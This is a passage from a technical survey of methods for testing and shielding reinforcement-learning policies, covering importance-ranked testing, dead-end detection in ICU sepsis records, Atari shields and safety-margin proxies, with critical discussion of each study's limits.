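Nearly all of the 613 failures must therefore have started in states where no policy meets the requirement, or in acceptable states where the drone failed by chance. A tester with only the random tests would have wrongly attributed hundreds of failures to the policy.

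Ranking the states also saved time, though proportionally less in stronger wind. At the lowest noise level, the procedure took 269 seconds with ranking and 1,793 seconds with queries in random order. At the highest, it took 2,422 and 4,016 seconds. The queries themselves took a fraction of a second. Ranking saved time by reducing the number of rounds, each of which recomputes the estimates for the whole model.

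### Skiing: testing a fifth of each cluster

The last experiment used the Atari game Skiing, in which the player steers downhill between trees and poles. A state consists of the skier's position, tilt and speed, which gives about 2.2 million states. Pranger and colleagues tested a publicly available policy and required it to avoid every collision.

To limit the number of tests, they grouped similar states with ranks above 0.8 into clusters and tested a random fifth of each cluster by running the agent from each chosen state for some steps. A whole cluster counted as unsafe if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. They then treated these verdicts as facts when recomputing the estimates.

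Clusters averaging 25 states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, as one would expect from testing a fifth of the states. Larger clusters saved less because a single failure marked more states as unsafe, and the procedure then had to test more around the enlarged unsafe region. The total running time, excluding the time spent drawing the results, fell only from 127 to 86 minutes because computing the estimates still took 40 minutes.

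The skiing agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. Testing from random positions would also have revealed those crashes, but the tester would have had to work out separately whether the skier could still have turned away.

Clustering removes the guarantee. Suppose a cluster has 25 states and the agent fails from only one of them. Testing five states chosen at random misses the failing state 80 percent of the time, and all 25 then count as safe. Even if the agent fails from five of the states, the tests miss all five 29 percent of the time.

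If the tests do find the one failing state, the other 24 are also counted as unsafe, although the agent handles them well. Either error can spread to earlier states when the estimates are recomputed. The method assumes that the agent behaves similarly in similar states. This is plausible for most states but less plausible near an obstacle, where a small change in position can determine whether the skier gets past.

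### In what sense the tests are optimal

*Test Where Decisions Matter* calls its selection of test cases optimal because the policy is always tested in the states most critical for safety. This is true if "most critical" means "highest-ranked", but the procedure can still use more queries than necessary. Suppose the walker's policy is to shelter in the hut, and the tester only wants to know whether Start is safe. One query at Start would be enough, but a tester who follows the ranking queries Fork first, although this walker never goes there.

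The rank also measures how much one bad choice raises the risk of death if every later choice is optimal, so it can understate the danger of repeating that choice. Suppose the walker in Hut can also climb onto the roof, falling to their death with probability 0.01 and otherwise returning to Hut. The rank of Hut is then only 0.01, but under a policy that always climbs, the walker eventually dies with probability 1.

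Danger can also build up across states. An agent that takes an unnecessary 1 percent risk of crashing at each of 100 steps will crash in 63 percent of runs, even if none of those decisions ranks high. Marzari and colleagues warn of the same effect in step-wise verification, where a policy can pass at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

In the gridworld, Pranger and colleagues did not query states with ranks close to 0. This did no harm, because the estimates were still enough to decide every state. On the mountain, skipping such states would leave Hut with estimates of 0 and 1, so the tester would know that it was still undecided.

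*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "optimal" in a stricter sense. The tester is given the policy but not the transition probabilities, and must decide from samples whether the policy's expected return exceeds a threshold, with an error probability of at most δ. The tester samples the actions in fixed proportions.

Ariu and colleagues prove that as δ shrinks, any reliable procedure needs on average at least about *T* · log(1/δ) samples. The constant *T* is large when a very similar MDP would have the opposite answer. They also give an algorithm that achieves this bound in the limit. Pranger and colleagues prove that their procedure terminates, but give no such lower bound on the number of queries.

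### Policies that choose at random

The procedure works only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. Pranger and colleagues leave policies that choose at random to future work. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes how to verify such policies by combining their action probabilities with the transition probabilities of the MDP. The procedure could do the same instead of deleting actions.

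For example, if the policy goes left at Fork with probability 0.9, the tester can replace both actions with a single one that leads to Goal with probability 0.9 and to Slide with probability 0.1. Both estimates for Fork then become 0.9. This works if the tester can read the probabilities from the network. A tester who sees only the chosen actions can only estimate the probabilities by querying the same state many times.

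### When the probabilities have to be learned

The procedure's guarantee holds only for the model, and testers often have a simulator but no model. Pranger and colleagues suggest learning the MDP while the policy trains, and several 2026 papers show what this would involve.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known graph with unknown transition probabilities. As the agent explores, the method counts the outcomes of each action and computes an interval for each probability. If the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it.

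A tester could use the same intervals, computing the pessimistic estimate from the least favourable probabilities and the optimistic estimate from the most favourable. The verdicts would then hold with the same confidence as the intervals. But the two estimates would still differ even after the tester had seen the policy's action in every state, and only more samples could narrow the gap. If 10 of 100 attempts to cross the bridge succeed, a standard 95 percent interval for the chance of success (from Hoeffding's inequality) runs from 0 to 24 percent. Narrowing it to about 1.4 points on either side takes 10,000 attempts.

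*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield computed from intervals carries over to the true MDP in experiments where either the graph or the smallest nonzero probability is known. Knowing one of these matters because samples alone cannot rule out a very rare transition. Similarly, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that verification reduces to analyzing an ordinary MDP if the intervals determine which transitions are possible.

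Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that no number of samples based only on the size of the MDP is enough to certify that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. If the only way to the target is a rare transition, with probability ε, the tester has to see it before certifying the policy, and the number of samples this takes grows without limit as ε shrinks.

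Knowing the smallest nonzero probability makes certification possible. Akshay and colleagues compute a certificate on a learned model from the expected number of steps to the target. They prove that the certificate also holds for the true MDP if the total error in the learned probabilities times the largest expected number of steps is below 1.

For example, if the expected number of steps is 200, the errors must add up to less than 0.005. This condition is stricter than necessary. Three of the seven test models failed it because rare transitions made the expected number of steps large, but the certificate was valid in all seven.

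For environments with too many states to list, *DreamTest* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a run will unfold and whether the agent will fail. It then searches for failures in these predictions instead of in the simulator. The predictions lack the bounds that intervals provide, so a tester still has to replay each predicted failure in the real environment before attributing it to the policy.

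## Intensive care records: estimating bad states when nothing can be simulated

A tester can replay a predicted failure in a game or a drone simulator, but not on a patient. In intensive care, the evidence about bad states usually comes from the records of past patients. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate from such records when a patient is beyond saving, and which treatments make that more likely. The study applied the method to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

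The method goes back to *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which studied agents that learn by trial and error and waste much of their training in regions where every action ends in failure. Its remedy was to limit how often the agent tries a risky action. The 2021 version has to estimate the risks from records alone.

### Dead-ends and rescue states

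Fatemi and colleagues define a dead-end as a state from which the patient dies with probability 1, whatever the treatment. They do not count death itself as a dead-end, so the bad states are the dead-ends plus death. On the icy mountain, Slide is the only dead-end.

A rescue state is one from which some policy reaches recovery with probability 1. Start, Path and Fork are rescue states, although a wrong choice in one of them can lead to a state that is not. Bridge and Hut are neither dead-ends nor rescue states. Hut has no route to Goal, and Fatemi and colleagues rule out states like it by requiring that a terminal state be reachable from every state.

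### Two value functions

To estimate the risk of death, Fatemi and colleagues give a reward of −1 for a step that ends in death and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. The return of a run is then −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is minus the probability of death. The best policy for this reward is the one with the lowest risk. If *m*(*s*) is the minimum risk of *s*, the best value is

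*V*_D(*s*) = −*m*(*s*).

It equals −1 exactly at the dead-ends. Discounting would break this property because later deaths would count for less, as they did for the Mario agents.

*Q*_D(*s*, *a*) is the value of giving treatment *a* first and the best treatments afterwards. The function *Q*_R uses a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for death, so it gives the highest achievable probability of recovery. The table shows both functions for the mountain, treating Crash as death and Goal as recovery.

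| State | Action | *Q*_D | *Q*_R | Limit, 1 + *Q*_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | road | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | shelter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | bridge | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Path | slow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | fast | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fork | left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | right | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | cross | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hut | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slide | brake, let go | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Except where the hut is involved, *Q*_R equals 1 + *Q*_D. This holds whenever every run ends in either death or recovery, because the policy that minimises the probability of death then also maximises the probability of recovery. With exact values, *Q*_R would be redundant, but estimates contain errors, and Fatemi and colleagues use *Q*_R to confirm *Q*_D.

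### A limit on risky treatments

Fatemi and colleagues require that if a treatment has a probability of at least λ of leading in one step to death or a dead-end, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if the treatment has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the policy should choose it no more than 20 percent of the time.

Nobody can calculate *d* without a list of the dead-ends. The rule therefore uses the value function instead:

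π(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + *Q*_D(*s*, *a*),

where π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy chooses *a* in *s*. To see why this is enough, split the deaths after treatment *a* into two groups. Some patients go straight to death or a dead-end, with probability *d*. Others first reach a state that still offers hope and then die despite the best care. Call the probability of this *e*. Then −*Q*_D = *d* + *e*, so the limit is 1 − *d* − *e*, which is never more than 1 − *d*.

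Taking the bridge at Start shows the effect of the extra term, *e*. For this action, *d* = 0, because Bridge is not a bad state, and *e* = 0.9. The original requirement would let the walker take the bridge every time, while the rule with *e* allows it at most one time in ten.

The rule reduces faults but does not eliminate them. Suppose a walker takes the bridge as often as the rule allows, otherwise takes the road, and goes fast at Path 80 percent of the time. This walker will crash in 23.4 percent of runs, although the minimum risk at Start is 0. In Slide, the walker cannot follow the rule, because both limits are 0 and the walker must choose an action. With 25 treatments to choose from, the rule is impossible to follow only if their average risk exceeds 96 percent.

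### From hospital charts to states

The sepsis study used MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The cohort had 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements per step. They grouped treatments into 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

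One set of measurements does not show whether a patient is getting better or worse, so it does not satisfy the Markov assumption. A recurrent neural network trained to predict the next measurements therefore compressed the patient's history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers, which served as the state.

Two more networks, trained with the same double deep Q-learning method as the Mario agents, estimated *Q*_D and *Q*_R. Because deaths were rare, Fatemi and colleagues added two steps to every 62 drawn from the records, each the final step of a patient who died. This helps the networks learn about deaths but makes deaths more common in training than in the hospital, so one cannot read the outputs directly as probabilities.

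### What the flags showed

Fatemi and colleagues gave a treatment a red flag if its estimated *Q*_D was at or below −0.25 and its estimated *Q*_R was at or below 0.75. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median values over all 25 treatments. The thresholds for yellow flags were −0.15 and 0.85. They chose these thresholds from histograms of the test patients to keep both false alarms and missed deaths low, so the reported error rates may be somewhat optimistic.

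The test group had 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. The table shows the percentage of patients with a red flag at each time before the end of the record, counting only those whose stay was long enough.

| Hours before the end | State: died | State: survived | Treatment given: died | Treatment given: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
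| 12 | 14.7 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.5 |

Four hours before the end, these rates correspond to about 62 red-flagged patients who died and 8 who survived, so nearly nine in ten patients with a red flag died. But 78 percent of the patients who died had no red flag at that point. Most of those who died were not hopeless cases on arrival, since 89.3 percent had no flag of either colour in their first eight hours.

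Fatemi and colleagues also looked at 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it. On average, survivors and those who died looked alike until shortly before the flag. The estimated values fell sharply 4 to 8 hours before it, just as doctors gave much more fluid and vasopressor. The treatments given had worse estimated values than the five best of the 25 treatments.

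Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the choice of treatment may help push patients into dead-ends. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had noticed the patients deteriorating and responded with higher doses. A first flag is also not proof of a dead-end, since 77 of the 151 patients survived. The sample leaves out anyone who died within 16 hours of the flag, which makes survival look more common than it was.

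### A value of −0.25 is not −1

Fatemi and colleagues prove that some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states in a finite MDP. In the mountain example, any value between −1 and −0.9 works. In their sepsis study, they use thresholds far from −1 and warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends.

Using the median also changes what a flag means. At Fork, the two values of *Q*_D are 0 and −1, with a median of −0.5, and the median of *Q*_R is 0.5. Fork would get a red flag, although a walker there only has to go left. A flagged patient may likewise have one good treatment among many dangerous ones. Such a state resembles a boundary state more than a bad one, and is more useful for a doctor to find.

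The limit on how often a treatment may be chosen holds despite some errors in the estimates, provided that the dead-ends have a value of exactly −1 and no other estimate is higher than the values of the following states justify. If the dead-ends are estimated at only −(1 − ε), the limit for a treatment that leads to a dead-end with probability λ rises from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. For example, if the estimate is −0.25, a treatment with an 80 percent chance of leading to a dead-end could make up 80 percent of choices instead of 20 percent.

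Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to raise flags earlier by estimating the whole distribution of returns. They then calculated the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes (the worst tenth when α = 0.1).

Because a patient either dies or survives, the exact worst-case average is −min(1, *p*/α), where *p* is the probability of death. With α = 0.1, every treatment with a risk of 10 percent or more scores −1, so going fast at Path, with a risk of 0.2, would score the same as going right at Fork. The measure therefore gives earlier warnings but no longer distinguishes dead-ends from lesser risks. With exact values, a lower threshold on the ordinary risk would have the same effect.

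The change also improved the estimates in practice. Killian and colleagues tested how well each method distinguished patients who died from those who survived, using 6,188 sepsis patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Much of the gain came from a penalty that makes treatments missing from the data look worse. Adding only this penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77. The new method's flags came about 10 hours earlier on average, but they also came earlier for survivors.

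### Treatments that nobody tried

If doctors never gave a treatment to patients in a certain state, the network has to extrapolate its effect from other cases. Fatemi and colleagues reply that they aim to find treatments to avoid, which takes less data than finding the best one. If a treatment usually ended in death, one can advise against it without knowing what would have worked. This is a good reason to trust a warning about a common treatment, but it doesn't fully remove the problem. *Q*_D is calculated on the assumption that the best treatment is given at every later step, so it also depends on extrapolated estimates for those treatments. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that some extrapolation probably remains.

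Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) show in *ICU-Sepsis* how much rare treatments can distort the minimum risk. They built an MDP with 716 states from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, and allowed a treatment in a state only if it appeared there more than 20 times. In the real data, 77 percent of patients survived. Under the model's best policy, 88 percent survive, or 96 percent with the cutoff of 5 used in earlier work.

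Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the best policy was exploiting rare treatments that had happened to turn out well. If a treatment saves 80 percent of patients, five patients in a row will all survive about a third of the time, and twenty about 1 percent. A search for the best of many treatments will pick out such lucky streaks, which can hide bad states. A strict cutoff can instead make a state look hopeless when an untried treatment would have helped.

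The uncertainty may also be greatest for the patients in most danger. *SAFER* (2025), a system for recommending treatments, attaches an uncertainty score to its predictions. In a comparison of 10 survivors and 10 patients who died, the scores rose over time among those who died. One suggested reason is that the training data contained few similar cases.

*Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) also estimates an undiscounted probability of death, but averages over the care doctors actually gave instead of assuming the best treatment. If nine in ten recorded walkers had gone right at Fork, this method would give Fork a risk of 0.9, although its minimum risk is 0. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare judging a state by bad decisions made in it to a learner driver who keeps driving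 off narrow roads and concludes that they are dangerous. They therefore train a separate policy only to stay safe, and measure the risk under that policy. Their proof that this identifies dead-ends assumes an environment without randomness, so it doesn't cover hospitals.

### What doctors knew and the records leave out

Doctors base their treatment choices partly on things they never write down. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if these hidden factors also affect survival, estimates from the records will be biased.

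Suppose half the patients in some recorded state are sicker than their charts show. Whatever the treatment, 60 percent of the sicker patients die, and 10 percent of the others do. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside and give a certain drug only to the sicker patients. In the records, the risk of death then appears to be 60 percent with the drug and 10 percent without it. The rule would let a policy choose this harmless drug at most 40 percent of the time. It would also put the state's minimum risk at 10 percent, when it is really 35 percent.

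A sensitivity analysis can show how much hidden factors could change such an estimate. The tester assumes a limit on how strongly these factors can influence treatment and survival, and computes a range of possible values instead of a single one. If the range is wide, the tester cannot tell from the records whether the treatment was at fault. The width depends on the assumed limit, which the tester cannot get from the records.

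Decisions to stop treatment cause a similar bias. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and the records have no label for this. The data then show a falling dose followed by death, which looks like a fatal mistake. Across studies, between 0 and 84 percent of intensive care deaths followed withdrawal of life support. Researchers usually exclude palliative patients, as *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes for the standard sepsis studies, but they can exclude only those they can identify.

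To support the claim that dead-ends exist in the data, Fatemi and colleagues cite nurses' notes about three patients who died. All three patients' notes mention comfort care as a plan or a possibility, and the researchers' definition of death also covers the disconnection of life support. A flagged state may therefore be one from which no treatment could save the patient, or one in which families and doctors usually decide to stop treatment.

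### Checking a flag without an experiment

No one can put a patient back into a flagged state and try the other 24 treatments, so a death after a flag is consistent with both a dead-end and a poor choice of treatment. The scores that Killian and colleagues report don't distinguish these explanations either, because a method that perfectly predicted which patients died would score 1 even if better care could have saved them all. The researchers therefore make no causal claims about treatments.

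Both teams also tested their methods on a small artificial grid, where the dead-ends are known. There, the version with worst-case averages raised the alarm about three steps earlier. This checks the algorithm but does not test the effect of hidden factors in hospital data.

Outcomes are also a noisy measure of the quality of care. *medR* (2026) notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one may die despite the best care, and proposes rewarding signs of stabilisation before the final outcome. That may help a policy learn, but the value function would then no longer equal minus the risk of death.

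A tester can at least get exact answers about a model built from the records. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a model checker to the ICU-Sepsis MDP. In this model, 87.51 percent of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3 percent under the worst, so about one in eight dies even under the best. Repeating the calculation from each state would identify the model's bad states.

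Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the doctors' policy saves 78 percent of patients in the model, which gives it an excess risk of nearly 10 percentage points. But choosing treatments at random also saves 78 percent. They attribute this to the removal of rare treatments, which leaves only reasonable ones to choose from. Another possible explanation is that the doctors used information the model lacks, in which case part of their apparent excess risk may not be real.

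Gross then trained a neural policy that matched the best possible survival rate, so its excess risk from admission was 0. In 93.4 percent of states, the most important input to its decision was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Such a policy may do badly with patients whose earlier doses followed different treatment practices, and the model cannot be used to test this. Gross warns against drawing medical conclusions from the model, as do Choudhary and colleagues.

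## Atari agents: how many wrong actions a state can bear

An Atari emulator, unlike a hospital, lets a tester save the situation at any moment and return to it as often as they like to see the effects of different mistakes. The importance rank measures how much harm one wrong choice does, assuming the best possible play afterwards. A tester may also want to know how many wrong actions in a row an agent can survive, since a policy that misjudges one state may misjudge the next few.

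### Steps to the nearest bad state

With a full model, we can count exactly. Let *d*(*s*) be the smallest number of steps in which an agent can get from *s* into a bad state. Then *d*(*s*) = 0 if *s* is bad, and otherwise

*d*(*s*) = 1 + min *d*(*s′*),

where the minimum runs over all states *s′* that some action can lead to from *s*. If no route leads to a bad state, *d*(*s*) is infinite. A search backwards from the bad states finds all the values in one pass.

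The boundary states are those with *d*(*s*) = 1. On the icy mountain, these are Path, Fork and Bridge. Start has *d*(*s*) = 2, because the walker can take the road and then slide by going fast, or take the bridge and fall. From Hut the walker can never reach a bad state.

If *d*(*s*) = 5, the agent can take any four actions and still have some chance of survival, though that chance may be small. For example, a walker at Start can take any one action without entering a bad state, but a walker who chooses "bridge" has a 90% chance of dying. A tester who wants a guarantee should instead count the steps to *N*, the set of states with no safe policy. In this example, *N* is only one step from Start.

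### 43 safety properties

No one has a list of the bad states in an Atari game. The console's 128 bytes of memory allow more than 10³⁰⁰ combinations, and the rules are implicit in the game's code. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses only the emulator.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games. Each property marks certain states as unsafe, using the life counter, the score or the colours of particular pixels. Many forbid losing a life. A narrower one, for the shooting game Assault, forbids firing so often that the gun overheats. Another, for Bowling, treats every throw that is not a strike as a violation. They admit that their choice of properties is subjective.

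Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven trained agents, built with five algorithms that included some of the best available at the time. They used 30 starts per game, which differed in how long the agent waited before playing. The games are deterministic once the start is fixed, so each start produces a single run. The results are exact for those 30 starts but do not cover others.

Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 had no violations in any of the 30 runs. Twenty-four of the properties were violated by all seven agents, and 4 were satisfied by all seven. For a given combination, usually either every run was safe or none was. These counts are for agents trained before 2021, and they do not show how many of the violations were avoidable, since a property that fails in every run may be very hard to satisfy.

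For some properties, though, the agents were clearly at fault. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if, before every violation, there was a state at most 10 frames earlier from which a safe strategy existed. Overheating is an example, because the agent can prevent it by stopping firing, even in the last frame before it would happen, but all seven agents let the gun overheat.

### Looking five steps ahead

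Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that can overrule the agent. Before each action, the shield simulates the next *H* steps in the emulator, first using the agent's own choices. If this leads to a violation, it goes back and tries other actions. The agent then takes the action its network scores highest among those that begin a safe run of *H* steps. If no such run exists, the shield leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

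Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the simple properties that the agents had violated. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a five-step shield on two of the agents, trained with DQN and IQN. It fixed some harder properties that the agents had almost satisfied. But the DQN agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the IQN agent still violated 21.

When a violation occurs despite the shield, the agent must have entered a state from which every five-step run contains a violation. In a deterministic game, such a state is bad. An earlier decision might have prevented the violation, but the shield's five-step lookahead was too short to identify that decision. In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw.

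Looking much further ahead in this way is impractical. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five actions, and each additional step multiplies that by 18. Most searches end early because the agent's own choices turn out to be safe, but the computation required rises steeply when they do not.

### What a short look-ahead misses

On the mountain, a walker at Fork who looks one step ahead sees no risk in going right, because it leads to Slide, where the walker has not yet crashed. Looking two steps ahead, the walker would estimate the risk at 50 percent, since braking might delay the crash. Looking three steps ahead raises the estimate to 75 percent, but the true risk is 100 percent.

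Brorholt and colleagues measured how the look-ahead affects their shields, which limit the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. In one test environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but is risky. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the risky road, and 40.1 percent of its runs were unsafe, compared with no unsafe runs at 100 steps or more.

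The improvement was more gradual in an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Unsafe runs fell from 47.1 percent with a look-ahead of 6 steps to 4 percent with 100 steps and 1.5 percent with 200. But the average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2, because the shield blocked more of the risky, high-reward routes.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked further ahead in five Atari games by replacing the emulator with a neural network trained to predict the game. Their shield samples 512 possible futures in which the agent follows its own policy. It simulates 15 steps of each and uses another network to estimate the danger up to step 30. If more than about 1 percent of the futures contain a violation, a separate policy trained only for safety takes over.

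This shield can intervene while a better policy could still avoid the danger, whereas the emulator-based shield intervenes only if the agent's action leaves no safe run of *H* steps. Over 10 million steps of training, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in Kung-Fu Master, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in the racing game Enduro. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method's error bound also requires a very accurate learned model. With these settings, the model's next-state probabilities may be off by at most 0.003 in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

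### The cost of random actions

In Pong, an agent can make a few wrong moves and still return the ball if it keeps the ball near the centre of its paddle, but not if it catches the ball with the edge. Grushin, Woods and colleagues quantified this tolerance in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and gave a fuller account in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

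They define the true criticality of a moment *t* as the expected loss of reward if the agent's next *n* actions are random:

*c*(*t*, *n*) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with *n* random actions, then the policy].

To estimate true criticality, they save the game at time *t*, play *n* random actions, let the policy continue, and repeat the process many times. This is too slow to do while an agent is operating, so they look for a proxy that is quick to compute and tends to rise with true criticality. They use the gap between the network's highest and lowest scores for the available actions. If one action scores far above another, a random choice is probably harmful.

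To link the two measures, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each agent and computed both at one moment in each game, with *n* ranging from 1 to 32. From these data they estimated, for each proxy value *p* and each *n*, a loss *b*(*p*, *n*) that true criticality stays below in 95 percent of situations. If the user can tolerate a loss of ζ, the safety margin is the largest *n* for which

*b*(*p*, *n′*) ≤ ζ for every tested *n′* ≤ *n*.

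A monitor can then look up the margin in a table while the agent runs. Collecting the data for two agents in each of two games took about a week on one computer.

When tested on 200 situations per agent that were not used for the estimates, the loss stayed below the 95 percent limit in 93 to 100 percent of cases. But the limit applies to the average loss over many random sequences, so a single sequence can cause a much larger loss. The table also leaves out the highest proxy values, where data were sparse, although these may occur at the most dangerous moments.

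### Thin by one measure, wide by the other

The mountain example shows how this margin differs from the number of steps to a bad state. Suppose a crash has a reward of -1, all other rewards are 0, and the policy is "road, slow, left". The expected loss is then the increase in the probability of a crash. The last column gives the number of random actions that keep this loss at or below 0.2, calculated from exact values instead of a proxy.

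| State | Steps to a bad state | Loss from 1 random action | Loss from 2 random actions | Random actions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Path | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Fork | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | any number |
| Hut | no route | 0 | 0 | any number |
| Slide | 0 | 0 | 0 | any number |

Bridge is one step from a bad state, but random actions do no harm there or in Slide, which matches both states' importance rank of 0. Start is further from the bad states than Path, but the agent can safely take fewer random actions from Start because one of the three actions available there leads to the bridge.

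The number of available actions matters too. If only one of 18 joystick moves is fatal, the agent is one step from a bad state, but a random move has a 1 in 18 chance of killing it.

The margin in random actions also depends on the policy. Suppose the walker's policy is to go right at Fork, which always ends in a crash. A random action crashes only half the time, so the expected loss is −0.5. The margin is therefore wide even though the agent is about to crash. The number of steps to a bad state is still 1.

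Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own policy causes the loss. They considered using the optimal policy as the baseline, which would make the measure independent of the agent, but finding that policy is often intractable. They expected their proxy to give a warning anyway, because the network's scores also reflect similar situations where it had learned that a wrong action was harmful.

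### Warnings before a death in Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested this on two agents, examining 100 games of Beamrider for each. In this game, the player shoots at approaching enemy ships. The table shows the average safety margin before the agent's ship was destroyed, for a tolerated loss of 0.5. The agents are named after the algorithms that trained them.

| Agent | Whole game | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
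|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| APE-X | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Four steps before the end, the A3C agent's margin was already well below its average, but the APE-X agent's margin was still normal. A warning for the APE-X agent would have come only in the last two steps.

In 47 percent of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy value just before the ship's destruction was among the highest 5 percent of all values, which correspond to the smallest safety margins. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22 percent. Warnings at random moments would have caught about 5 percent of losses, so the proxy is clearly informative, although it missed more than half of each agent's losses.

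Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only 5 percent of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. The data do not establish this, because the ship may already have been in a bad state just before it was destroyed. A tester could check by reloading the game at each warning and searching for a safe continuation, as the emulator-based shield does.

### Smaller mistakes and other proxies

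A trained policy rarely errs by choosing completely at random. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) study small errors in the movements of robot arms that have learned by imitating people. They train a second network, the adversary, to make the robot fail by adding small disturbances to its actions. A state is critical if the adversary's disturbance there makes failure much more likely. Like the number of steps to a bad state, this measure is based on harmful errors rather than an average over random ones, but it applies to one particular policy and covers only small errors.

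In a task where the robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the measure peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. Two other measures, which like the Beamrider proxy are based on differences between the scores of all possible actions, peaked instead when the robot was touching objects. Giving critical states more weight in training raised the average success rate over four simulated tasks from 48.5 to 61.5 percent, though it did not help with inserting a peg.

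Other recent proxies measure the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. *CARL* (2025) uses the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the policy gives several actions similar probabilities. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a robot's policy and measures how much they differ. Both papers report that their proxy is related to criticality estimated from the outcomes of runs.

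These proxies can rank states in the opposite order from the one used in Beamrider. If a policy goes left at Fork with probability 0.999, the gap between its log-probabilities is large and its entropy is close to 0. If it chooses left and right equally often, the gap is 0 and the entropy is at its maximum. A large gap therefore flags states where the policy strongly prefers one action, and high entropy flags states where it has no clear preference. Neither would reliably reveal a policy that confidently goes right, because its entropy is low and its gap is just as large as that of a policy that confidently goes left.

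## Judging failures by comparing policies when the sets cannot be computed

A tester can find a mistake that the tested policy makes with complete confidence by comparing it with a second policy. If the tested policy always goes right at Fork and crashes, while the second goes left and reaches the goal, the tester can tell that the crash was avoidable without having a list of bad states.

Such comparisons are most useful in large simulators, where nobody can compute the bad states and a tester can easily start from one by accident. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested a Lunar Lander agent from states reached by random play. They then searched from the states where the agent failed and found that at least half the failures were unavoidable.

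### What a success proves and a failure does not

One run that reaches the goal, under any policy, proves that its start state is not bad, as with the reference traces in Super Mario Bros. In a deterministic environment, it also proves that any failure from that state was avoidable. A run that only survives a fixed number of steps is not enough.

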